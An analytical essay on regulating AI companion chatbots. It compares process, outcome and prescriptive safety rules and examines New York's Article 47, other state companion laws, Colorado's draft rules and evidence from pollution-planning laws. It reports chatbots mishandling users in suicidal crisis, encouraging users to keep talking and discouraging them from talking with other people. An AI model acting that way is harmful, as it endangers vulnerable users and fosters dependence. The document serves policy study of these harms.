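# Regulating AI companions through required safety processes instead of outcome standards

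## AI companions and three ways to write a safety rule

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for a continuing, human-like relationship with its user. Some products are built mainly for this. On Character.AI, people create or talk to "characters", which may be fictional people, celebrities or anime figures, and Replika offers each user a customisable friend or partner. People also turn general assistants such as ChatGPT into companions by telling them about their day, talking through their feelings or giving them a name and a personality. Safety laws place their duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available.

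Estimates of how many people use AI companions vary widely, mostly because the surveys used different questions. The best-known figure is from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit. It found that 72 per cent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 per cent did so a few times a month or more. The questionnaire allowed teenagers to count ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion, although Futurism reported that the definition left out general chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures from a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025, which covered particular purposes instead. In that survey, 64 per cent of US teenagers used chatbots at all, 16 per cent had used them for casual conversation and 12 per cent had used them for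 emotional support or advice. Outside the United States, the best recent source is a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported the result in November.

The figures for adults diverge in the same way. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", a group that includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement or personal advice in the past six months. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4 per cent of adults use chatbots for companionship and 10 per cent for emotional support. Only a fifth of Elon's group had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5 per cent of adults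 online, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. The share who get emotional support from chatbots rises to one in five among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13.

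Lawmakers have mainly been concerned with three harms. One is the mishandled crisis, in which a user reveals suicidal thoughts and the chatbot ignores them or makes things worse. A respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to voice suicidal feelings without anyone judging or acting on them. Two families sued after their teenage sons died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intimate and sexualised conversations with a Character.AI character. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT over several months.

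Another harm is dependence. In Elon's group, 24 per cent said they would miss their conversations with AI "a lot", 27 per cent said the chatbot sometimes wants to keep them talking, and 6 per cent said it sometimes discourages them from talking with other people. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but could not tell whether loneliness leads them to use companions, using companions makes them lonely, or something else causes both.

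Lawmakers also worried about sexual content reaching minors. Common Sense Media (2026) found that one in six children who had used chatbots had seen "inappropriate material", a wider category than sexual content, and that only a third of those children told a trusted adult. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits alleged links to teenagers' suicides, as Robb noted in a presentation on companion platforms. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* adds manipulation, loss of privacy and unsafe mental health advice to these concerns.

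### Prescriptive rules, outcome standards and management-based regulation

A legislature can act against these harms at different stages of a company's work. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divided that work into planning, acting and output, and sorted rules by the stage they target. The draft rules below are hypothetical examples for a companion chatbot, and each applies to one stage.

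A prescriptive rule requires a specific action or design. For example, it might require a chatbot to show the number of a crisis service in its next reply after a user expresses a wish to die. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation, and it applies at the acting stage. An inspector can check compliance in an afternoon. The operator has complied once the number appears, even if the user never calls it.

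An outcome standard sets a result and leaves the method to the company. For example, it might require that, in test conversations the regulator writes, the chatbot recognise at least 95 of every 100 users in danger and flag no more than 2 of every 100 others. The 95 is a minimum detection rate, and the 2 is a maximum false alarm rate. The company may meet these limits with a better model, human reviewers or a method the regulator never thought of. Coglianese and Lazer call this performance-based regulation.

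Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage. Such a rule might read: "Every operator must assess in writing how its chatbot could harm a user in crisis, adopt controls against each danger it finds, record how those controls perform, and revise them at least once a year." It does not prescribe what the chatbot must reply or what score it must achieve.

Actual laws rarely fit just one of these types. The companion laws that began with New York's in 2025 mostly require a safety protocol, meaning the operator's own procedure for detecting a danger to a user and responding to it. A management-based rule would also require a risk assessment before the protocol and a review after it, which these laws often omit. Duties to publish information are also hard to classify. Coglianese and Lazer count a disclosure rule as a basic form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to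 make managers notice and care about the harm their firm does. If the purpose is only to inform the public, they treat disclosure as a goal in itself, which a regulator may pursue with any type of rule.

### The plan-do-check-act cycle

Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) proposes management-based regulation for AI. It describes the routine this regulation would require as a Deming cycle, named after the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. The cycle repeats four steps: plan, do, check, act. It is easiest to follow with an example, such as a small company whose users write stories together with a fictional character.

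To plan, the company documents what its chatbot is for, how people actually use it, and how it could fail or do harm. Suppose the staff notice that some users express their own despair through the character they are playing. A filter that looks for direct statements in the user's own voice will miss these messages. The company records this as a hazard, judges how likely and how serious it is, and chooses a second filter as a control, one that reads the whole conversation, not just the latest message.

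In the "do" step, the company carries out the plan. Engineers install the filter, and the company trains people to review flagged conversations and decides who is on duty at night. A plan can fail at this step for mundane reasons, such as the filter running only in the English version of the app.

Checking means finding out whether the control works. Staff can estimate the filter's detection and false alarm rates by reading a sample of conversations, including ones it did not flag. Coglianese and Crum also mention channels for users to report harm after release, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail.

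In the "act" step, the company responds to what the check found. If the filter catches despair in realistic stories but also flags every ghost story as an emergency, the company adjusts the filter, records the change and revises the hazard list. The next round starts from the revised list. A new underlying model should also trigger a round, since a control tuned to the old model may not suit the new one.

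Regulators can require approval of the plan beforehand, inspect records afterwards, or rely on outside auditors. They can also choose how much detail to write into the rule, and Coglianese and Lazer see a tension in that choice. If a rule requires only "appropriate" procedures, an inspector has little basis for calling any procedure inadequate, but if it specifies every procedure, it becomes a prescriptive rule again and the company loses the freedom to fit controls to its own product.

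### When a process rule makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule type should depend on what the government can find out at reasonable cost. They ask how similar the regulated companies are and how well the regulator can measure the results it cares about.

When companies run similar operations with stable technology, a regulator can study the problem once and prescribe a solution for everyone. If their operations differ or their technology changes quickly, a single prescription will be too strict for some and too lax for others. An outcome standard suits varied companies because each can choose how to meet the target, but it works only if somebody can measure whether they met it. Management-based regulation is most justified when companies are too varied for one prescription and their results are too costly to measure. It relies on companies knowing their own operations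 better than the regulator does. Coglianese and Lazer present this as a general tendency, other things being equal, and accept that management-based regulation may sometimes be the best choice for a uniform industry too.

They also define "measurable" broadly, which matters for chatbots. An outcome standard can work if the regulator can measure a proxy closely correlated with the harm, even if it can't observe the harm itself.

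Companies may not follow a process rule usefully even when there is good reason to use one, and Coglianese and Lazer model why. Let C be the cost of planning and M the company's net gain from carrying out its plan. The company learns M only after planning, so beforehand it has an expectation, E(M).

- If E(M) is greater than C and M turns out positive, the company plans and acts without any law.
- If E(M) is less than C but M would turn out positive, the law need only force the company to plan. Once it has looked, it will act in its own interest.
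- If E(M) is greater than C but M turns out negative, the company plans willingly and then shelves the plan. The law has to enforce the carrying out.
- If E(M) is less than C and M is negative as well, the law has to enforce both. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

Their own numbers show that requiring companies to fix the problems they find, without requiring them to look, discourages looking. If a company sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, E(M) is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a problem the regulator then forces it to fix for $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not looking. A company that is required to look still has a reason to hide what it finds, so the regulator needs access to the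 underlying data as well as the finished plan.

For AI companions, the sign of M probably depends on the harm. A crisis referral, which directs the user to a suicide or crisis service, costs an operator almost nothing and may prevent a lawsuit. Reducing dependence can lower revenue, since paying users may spend less time with the product. A rule that only requires a plan would therefore probably help somewhat with crises but do little about dependence, unless the penalty for not carrying out the plan, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the lost revenue.

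### The argument for AI, and its weak point

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI meets both of the 2003 conditions to an unusual degree. AI systems change quickly and differ in design, training data and above all use, since people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Their harms are just as varied, so a regulator would struggle to list the results it wants to forbid, let alone monitor them, and developers will nearly always know more than the regulator does. Coglianese and Crum call fixed rules "guardrails", which are useful along a road whose course is known, and a required management process a "leash", which allows movement as long as someone holds the other end.

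Coglianese and Crum allow for exceptions. They accept that an AI system with one narrow task, such as braking a car, should pass the same performance test as any other system that does it. They also suggest that a law might prescribe how a chatbot replies when a user asks for help with self-harm, for instance by giving information about a crisis line, because that risk is so well specified. The management duty would still apply to everything such a rule did not cover.

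That concession concerns the situation most companion laws address, so the general argument about AI does not automatically apply to companions. The point about variety applies fairly well. Among the people in Elon's survey, 83 per cent had used ChatGPT and 8 per cent Character.AI, products with different purposes and typical conversations. A horror story would constantly trigger a word filter that suits a homework assistant. It is much less clear that the point about measurement applies, since anyone with an account can send a companion chatbot a test message and read the answer.

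Coglianese and Crum warn that their preferred approach can fail without continuing oversight, because companies may "go through the motions" and produce the required analyses and plans only for form's sake. Sociologists of law use the term symbolic compliance for policies, offices and reports that show obedience to a rule without changing the conduct it targets. To prevent this, Coglianese and Crum propose audits by regulators or third parties with enough access to information about a system's training and operation to assess it meaningfully. They leave open who should do the audits and exactly what the auditors should see. These details matter because the approach's advantage comes from letting companies decide for themselves, and an auditor who can only confirm that a plan exists can't tell whether it has changed the company's conduct.

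### Three meanings of "outcome"

People in this debate use "outcome" to mean at least three different things, and whether a regulator can measure the outcome of a companion chatbot depends on the meaning.

The word can also mean what the chatbot says, which is how the draft outcome standard above uses it. Replies are easy to collect, and a regulator can repeat the same test on every product. How well such tests predict behaviour in long, real conversations is a question for the research on chatbots and users in crisis. Good replies are also only a proxy for safety, valid to the extent that users who receive them come to less harm.

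An outcome can mean what happens to one user, such as whether that person sought help, became isolated, was injured or died. Courts deal with these outcomes, usually after the worst harm has occurred and with the full record of the conversations. Even when the facts are clear, the cause may still be in dispute, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

It can also mean the rate of harm among all users. Public health officials would most like to know this rate, and a law could in principle limit it, but the arithmetic makes this difficult for suicide.

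The US rate is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Tsai (2025), in *Suicide Rates Largely Unchanged in 2023, but Still High*, gives 14.1 for 2023, almost the same as in 2018. For 2024, KFF's *Suicide Deaths* has 13.7 after adjustment for age, and the 48,824 deaths that Ruder (2026), in *Suicide rises to 10th-leading cause of death in 2024*, reports work out at a little over 14 without it. Take an operator with a million users who are just like the general population. The expected number of suicides among them in a year is

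1,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 140.

The actual number will vary from year to year by chance. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the expected number, here √140, or about 12. If the product doesn't change, the count will therefore fall between 117 and 163 in roughly 19 years out of 20.

Now suppose that a new version of the chatbot raises the risk by 10 per cent, so that the expected number of deaths rises to 154. The 14 additional deaths would be a terrible result, but they are only slightly larger than one standard deviation. Even if the new version had no effect, a count of 154 or more would occur about one year in eight. A regulator that treated only a count above 163 as evidence would miss the increase in more than three years out of four. A protocol that prevented a tenth of the deaths would be about as hard to detect.

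With nearly six million users, a regulator would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise within a year, and the largest operators have more users than that. But the calculation depends on knowing what the rate would have been without the chatbot. Companion users are younger than average and, on Gallup's evidence, lonelier. If their risk was already 10 per cent above the national rate before they opened the app, a larger sample would only measure that difference more precisely, and the regulator would need a comparison group of similar people who do not use companions. A more basic obstacle is that an operator does not ordinarily learn that a user has died and sees only that the account has gone quiet, as it does when someone loses interest.

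A regulator could instead count suicidal thoughts, which are more common than deaths. In 2024, 14.3 million people in the United States reported serious thoughts of suicide, according to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts*, or nearly 300 for every suicide death. Chance variation hardly matters with numbers that large. But death certificates don't record suicidal thoughts, so either someone has to survey users or the chatbot has to detect the thoughts in conversation. An operator that improves its chatbot's detection will then report more of them.

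## New York's 2025 companion law and the states that followed it

New York was the first state to regulate AI companions, and its law avoids these measurement problems because it doesn't require companies to measure anything. The legislature enacted the law in May 2025 as Part U of a much longer bill, and it took effect on 5 November 2025 as Article 47 of the General Business Law. The article has five sections, one of which is a routine severability clause. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces all five.

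### What Article 47 requires

The law applies to systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user", whether romantic or platonic. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a system qualifies only if it remembers past sessions and preferences, asks emotional questions the user did not prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that discussed a user's divorce every evening but never asked an unprompted emotional question would seem to fall outside the law. Few companies are likely to avoid the law this way, since a follow-up such as "Did you manage to sleep?" probably counts as an unprompted emotional question.

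Article 47 excludes customer-service bots, tools for a company's own staff, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. ChatGPT might fall under the last exclusion. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) find this unclear and argue that the law should cover it. They contrast New York's wording with that of California's SB 243, which excludes only systems "used only for" such purposes and so appears to cover ChatGPT. The difference matters because ten times as many people in Elon's survey had used ChatGPT as had used Character.AI.

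The duties apply to anyone who operates or provides an AI companion, including affiliates and beneficial owners. They give the same protection to adults and minors who use one for personal purposes within the state.

Section 1701 contains the main duty, which is that an operator may not provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" at "detecting and addressing" a user's suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm. At a minimum, the protocol must provide for detecting such expressions and referring the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 line or a crisis text line. An operator without a protocol therefore breaks the law as soon as it has a New York user, even if no one has been harmed.

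The statute is less clear about what "addressing" adds. It makes detection and referral the minimum, which implies that reasonable efforts may involve more, but it gives no example. A chatbot that displays the crisis number and then continues the same despairing scene has done both, but a court could reasonably doubt that this counts as "addressing."

Section 1702 requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Fraser and colleagues consider the notice easy to provide and worth having, but they doubt that it does much to reduce dependence. The psychological research they review suggests that users typically know they are talking to software and become attached anyway.

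Under section 1703, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a current or imminent violation and can seek up to $15,000 for each day it lasts. The money goes to a suicide prevention fund created by the same bill. Because the maximum is set per day and not per user, a single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $5.5 million, however many users the operator has in New York. That would ruin a small start-up. For a large company, it is more than enough to justify adding a crisis referral, but perhaps not paying human reviewers to work overnight.

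Article 47 does not expressly let injured people sue. Section 1703 gives enforcement to the attorney general and mentions nobody else, and the other four sections give users no claim. Fraser and colleagues write that the New York and California statutes both create a new tort that lets victims claim damages, but the text of Article 47 does not support this for New York. New York courts sometimes infer a private right of action when a statute is silent, but they are reluctant to do so where the legislature has put a public official in charge of enforcement. Families can still bring ordinary claims such as negligence, which do not depend on Article 47.

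The law omits much of what a safety engineer would expect. It sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. An operator does not have to test its protocol before or after release, review it when replacing the underlying model, or assess how else its product might endanger someone in crisis. Nor does it have to publish the protocol, send it to the state or report how often it was used. If a filter misses most of the people it should catch, the attorney general will have to learn this from a complaint, a news story or a test account.

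### Whether this is management-based regulation

AGORA classifies Article 47 under "performance requirements" and disclosure, while Fraser and colleagues call it "command and control". It also looks like management-based regulation, since it requires companies to have a protocol but largely lets them decide what it contains.

Fraser and colleagues use "command and control" to describe who writes and enforces a rule, while Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a company's work they govern. Fraser and colleagues distinguish statutes drafted with little industry involvement from codes that industry drafts under a regulator's supervision and from promises that a company makes to itself. A statute requiring every operator to plan, check and revise would therefore be command and control in their sense and management-based in the sense used here. Whether a law is management-based depends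 on which stage each of its clauses governs.

The notice requirement is prescriptive because it orders a specific act at specific times, and the crisis referral is prescriptive too. Detection is harder to classify. AGORA's label has some logic, because the law names something the system must achieve, but an outcome standard needs a level, and "reasonable efforts" describes how hard the operator tried. An operator could meet that standard with a filter that misses half of the users in danger, or fail it with one that misses a tenth if a cheap fix was available.

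Article 47 requires a "protocol", which demands less than a management-based rule would. Some users of the small story-writing company described earlier voice their own despair through a character. A management-based rule would make the company look for that hazard and check its control. Under Article 47, the company can install a filter for direct statements, attach the crisis number and do nothing more. The legislature has already done part of the planning by picking the hazard, and the company chooses the control and puts it into operation. The text doesn't require the company to check the control or act on what a check would reveal, so the law covers perhaps a step and a half of the four-step cycle.

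A court might still hold that an operator who never tested its filter did not make "reasonable" efforts, especially once competitors routinely test theirs. But that would take a lawsuit that only the attorney general can bring, and operators would learn what the duty was only after one of them had breached it. As written, Article 47 is better described as a prescriptive law that requires one safety feature and specifies it loosely.

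The best-known process rules, in pollution control and food safety, required companies to study their own operations, write a plan and revisit it. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, such a rule helps by making a company examine something it would otherwise have ignored. Article 47 requires no such examination, so even if planning laws reduced pollution, that is little reason to expect New York's law to reduce harm.

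The poor results in those fields apply only partly to New York's law. Planning laws typically fail by producing written plans that nobody reads, and New York doesn't require a written plan. Its law is more likely to fail because a company installs a filter that works badly and nobody examines it. Direct tests of how companion chatbots respond when a user is in danger are better evidence about that risk than any study of factories.

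### Twelve states

Other legislatures moved quickly. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

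All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and all twelve require a protocol that detects suicidal ideation or self-harm and refers the user to help. Most follow New York in barring operators from offering the product without such a protocol. Several later laws extend the protocol to other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, violence towards others and eating disorders. Some require the operator to post the protocol on its website, and California also collects counts of crisis referrals. Every state except New York and Rhode Island adds duties to protect minors, and Connecticut even forbids offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably interact with them in certain harmful ways.

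The most substantial addition for users in crisis is a requirement to escalate. New York requires nothing after the referral, even if the user ignores it and keeps describing a wish to die. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require the protocol to include further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention" when someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

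Oregon's clause gives an inspector clinical practice to compare the protocol with, which "reasonable efforts" does not. An operator that invented its escalation steps without consulting a clinician would have trouble defending them. The comparison may still be loose, because clinical practice mostly concerns what a trained person does with a patient. Someone has to adapt it for a product that is available all night, cannot see the user and may be playing a fictional character at the time.

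Tobey and colleagues write that Hawaii's is the only other state law that refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because it requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. Colorado's law seems to do so too, since the attorney general's draft rules define the same phrase as a term used in the statute. Those rules go much further than any of the clauses above.

### Colorado's proposed rules

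Colorado's legislature passed its Chatbot Safety Act in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires an annual report to the attorney general, including any additional metrics the attorney general considers necessary to judge whether the safeguards work, but does not specify those metrics. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* cites this gap as a reason for writing rules, which the act allowed but did not require. The office published a first draft of the rules on 11 August 2026 as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026).

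Part of Colorado's draft clarifies wording that New York left open. New York doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so an operator might restart the three-hour clock whenever a user opens a new chat. Colorado would count exchanges as continuous even if they include temporary pauses or span separate threads and chatbot profiles. The draft also defines the trigger for escalation as signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm risk that recur throughout a user's interactions, or that an evidence-based method rates as a heightened risk.

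Other parts supply the missing steps of the management cycle. The act requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with minors or isolating them from other people. The draft lists what the department will consider when it decides whether an operator's measures were reasonable:

- whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, including scenarios in which the chatbot might encourage secrecy, urge withdrawal from parents or use guilt and loneliness to prolong a conversation;
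- whether the safeguards still worked after a model update or a new feature;
- whether the operator monitored the service and acted on users' reports;
- whether it promptly fixed the weaknesses it found.

This is in effect a requirement to check and act, and it applies to dependence, the harm that operators have the least commercial reason to reduce. Colorado's operators would know in advance what the attorney general will look for, whereas a New York court would have to decide what "reasonable" means after the event. But because these are factors and not separate duties, a Colorado operator that skipped the tests could still argue that its measures were reasonable on other grounds.

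The draft addresses suicide and self-harm mainly through the annual report. Operators would have to describe their protocols in enough detail for the department to evaluate them. The draft's examples include the threshold for human review, the treatment of ambiguous statements, and the circumstances in which the system detects a risk but offers no help. Operators would also have to explain how they find and handle failures, including people the protocol missed, and report their chosen metrics over time. The department could demand the underlying records or a demonstration, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. Coglianese and Lazer's model requires this kind of access to underlying data.

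The draft is weaker on the numbers themselves. Each operator would report its crisis referrals, the total number of conversations, and the accuracy of its referrals, meaning the share that went to users who really did show suicidal ideation or a risk of self-harm. Write R for the number of referrals, N for the number of conversations, a for the accuracy, and D for the number of conversations in which the user was truly in danger. Counting by conversation,

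false alarm rate = R(1 − a) / (N − D)

detection rate = Ra / D.

The regulator receives R, N and a, but not D. It can still estimate the false alarm rate closely because D is tiny compared with N, but it can't work out the detection rate without D.

Two operators might each have a million conversations, 1,500 of them involving real danger, a share close to the 0.15 per cent that Fraser and colleagues cite from OpenAI. One operator makes 2,000 referrals, of which 1,200 are correct, and the other makes 500, of which 300 are correct. Both report an accuracy of 60 per cent, but the first has caught 80 per cent of the people in danger and the second 20 per cent. The difference in referral counts is a clue, but the second operator can say that its users are less troubled, and no one could disprove that from the three figures.

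Sampling the conversations that each filter did not flag would show which operator misses more cases. In 10,000 such conversations chosen at random from each operator, careful readers would expect to find about three missed cases at the first and twelve at the second. The August draft does not require this sampling. Its paragraph on failures comes close, but it lets the operator choose the metric, and an operator with a poor detection rate has a strong incentive to report something else.

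The standard for a correct referral raises another problem. The draft defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for sensitivity and specificity (its detection and false alarm rates). Its examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. Both rely on a person's answers to direct questions, so the research behind them does not show that a filter that infers danger from a chat about something else works. Operators would need to validate their filters separately, perhaps by comparing the flags with the answers of users who agreed to take the questionnaire.

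The draft sets no minimum score and requires no independent audit. It also contains at least one clear error, because the first report would be due by 1 July 2027 but would cover all of 2027. Even so, an operator that followed the draft would complete most of the plan-do-check-act cycle, and the state could inspect the records. Evidence from fuller process regimes is therefore much more relevant to Colorado than to New York.

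It is uncertain how much of it will survive. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. For the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) wrote in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the revision kept the January start date and that companies would see the final rules only shortly before it. The Chamber asked for at least twelve more months. The department had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but the Chamber considered this too vague to plan around.

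Safety advocates have their own reason to dislike that statement. An operator that never tests its filter is usually careless rather than malicious, so an attorney general who pursues only intentional violations would leave it alone. Wilson (2026) reported in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents already objected that terms in the statute such as "reasonable measures" leave too much to the companies, and that they want a stronger law next year. The August draft partly addresses that complaint by stating what the department would look for.

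### Enforcement in New York

On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET) is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and covers subjects including data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, according to James's *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit will enforce the state's AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy.

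New York's AI enforcement unit will have to divide its attention between AI companions and other work. From January 2027 it will also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Further chatbot protections for children follow in June 2027, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). State legislators have also drafted an Article 48 on companion features they consider unsafe for minors.

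Specialist staff probably matter more for Article 47 than for those other laws. The state will receive incident reports under the RAISE Act, but Article 47 requires none, so the unit will have to look for violations itself. An investigator with a few test accounts could find out in a day whether a chatbot gives the three-hour notice and whether it responds to a plain statement of suicidal intent with a referral. But to show that an operator's detection efforts were unreasonable, the unit would need the operator's own data, which the law does not require the operator to collect.

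### Lobbying over scope, and federal pre-emption

Companies have fought over both what the laws require and which products they cover. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in September that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. In Colorado, one of the bill's sponsors told The Colorado Sun that the sponsors had worked with technology companies on something the companies could reasonably implement. The trade group NetChoice later asked the state to clarify in its rules that the act does not cover general-purpose productivity tools.

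Legislatures normally consult the companies a law will bind, and those companies know which duties are workable. But while a weakened protocol clause still requires every operator to do something for a user in crisis, an exemption for general-purpose assistants would require nothing from the operator of the product that most people in Elon's companion group had used, however good the clause is. The exemption also depends on how a company designs and markets its product, while the danger arises from how people use it; Adam Raine, for instance, was using a general assistant.

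Colorado's August draft would make such an exemption harder to claim. The act exempts services primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by businesses. Under the draft, the department would consider, among other factors, whether any consumer can use the interface. A chatbot with a public website and a free tier would have trouble qualifying.

The federal government has challenged state AI laws more broadly. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to contest them in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The order lacks the power of an act of Congress to pre-empt state law, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. But it creates legal uncertainty, and states that do not comply risk losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology.

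An executive order cannot repeal Article 47, so operators still have to follow it unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. New York has a fair answer to the interstate commerce objection, because the article protects only people who use a companion within the state. The free-speech argument is probably a greater threat to the clauses that dictate what operators tell users, such as the three-hour notice and the crisis referral, than to a duty to test a filter and keep the results. Colorado's reporting requirement falls somewhere in between, because it makes a company describe its own conduct, but to a regulator rather than to its users.

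## Pollution-planning laws in fourteen US states

The companion laws are too recent to have a track record, but required planning is much older. Around 1990, US states began requiring factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, and economists have since studied whether those factories polluted less.

Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) trace the law to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s the campaign group MassPIRG seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to avoid this, and the legislature unanimously approved the resulting planning law.

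The Massachusetts General Court's *Toxics use reduction plans*, the planning section of the state's law, applies to plants that use large quantities of listed chemicals. A workshop that cleans metal parts with a solvent, for example, must work out how much solvent it uses now, how much it expects to use, and how much becomes waste or emissions. It must evaluate technologies, procedures and training that might reduce those amounts, then list the changes it intends to make, with a timetable and the expected cost and savings of each. Six months before the plan is due, it must notify all its employees and invite suggestions. According to the Toxics Use Reduction Institute's guidance, *Developing TUR Plans*, a state-certified planner must confirm that the plan meets the official criteria, and a senior manager must sign to affirm that it is accurate. The plan stays at the plant, where officials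 can ask to see it, and the state receives a summary.

The workshop does not have to carry out the plan, so it could list a new cleaning process, never buy it, and still comply. The act also sets no limit on its solvent use. Massachusetts General Laws' *Statewide reduction goal* set a target for industry to generate half as much toxic byproduct by 1997 as it had in 1987, but that target applied to the state as a whole.

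Other states passed similar laws within a few years. TURI's *Pollution Prevention and Waste Reduction Planning* (1992) counted 26 states with recent laws on preventing pollution or reducing waste, 14 of which required facility plans. The details varied by state. Arizona, for example, requires plants above certain thresholds to carry out their plans as well as prepare them, according to ADEQ, the state's environmental agency.

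### What Bennear measured

The main study of these laws, *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007), uses the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that Congress created in 1986. Manufacturing plants that make or use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report every year how many pounds of it they release. The register covered about 300 chemicals at first and later more than 600, according to *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011). Plants had to report their releases in states with and without planning laws, so researchers could compare the two groups on the same measure.

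Bennear used data on just over 31,000 plants, followed over time, and compared changes at plants in the 14 states that adopted planning laws with changes elsewhere. Ignoring the statistical controls, the comparison is

effect = (change at plants with a planning law) − (change at plants without one).

This method compares changes, so a state whose factories were always cleaner does not distort the result, and neither does a national trend that affects both groups equally.

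The study examined the total pounds of toxic chemicals that each plant released, whether the plant took steps to prevent pollution at the source, and how many chemicals it reported. Plants under planning laws cut their releases by more than other plants did and were more likely to take preventive steps. Bennear concludes from these two results that the laws had a measurable positive effect. The conclusion does not draw on the number of chemicals reported.

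Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* cites a related chapter by Bennear, which found that plants under the laws reduced their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. The figure is hard to interpret because Coglianese and Nash don't say what period it covers. The average plant in Bui and Kapon's sample released about 197,000 pounds a year, so 60,000 pounds would be roughly 30 per cent of one year's releases. That percentage is only a guide, because the sample contains only plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003.

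The effect may fade over time, because a plant will probably find its cheapest improvements in the first plan and fewer in each update. The current Massachusetts law seems to account for this by letting a plant, after one plan and two updates, instead plan to save other resources or adopt a general environmental management system.

### Problems with the data and the comparison

Plants estimate and report their own releases. A comparison of percentage changes would still be accurate if every plant understated its releases by the same proportion, but a planning law could change how plants report. A planner who traces solvent through a workshop may discover emissions that earlier estimates missed, which would make a real improvement look smaller. A plant that has just promised a reduction might also choose whichever estimate makes the reduction look larger. Bui and Kapon found that filing fees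 and penalties for failing to report affected the recorded releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, so the chance of being checked seems to affect what plants report. Plants also report their own preventive steps, which are easier to exaggerate than a quantity of solvent.

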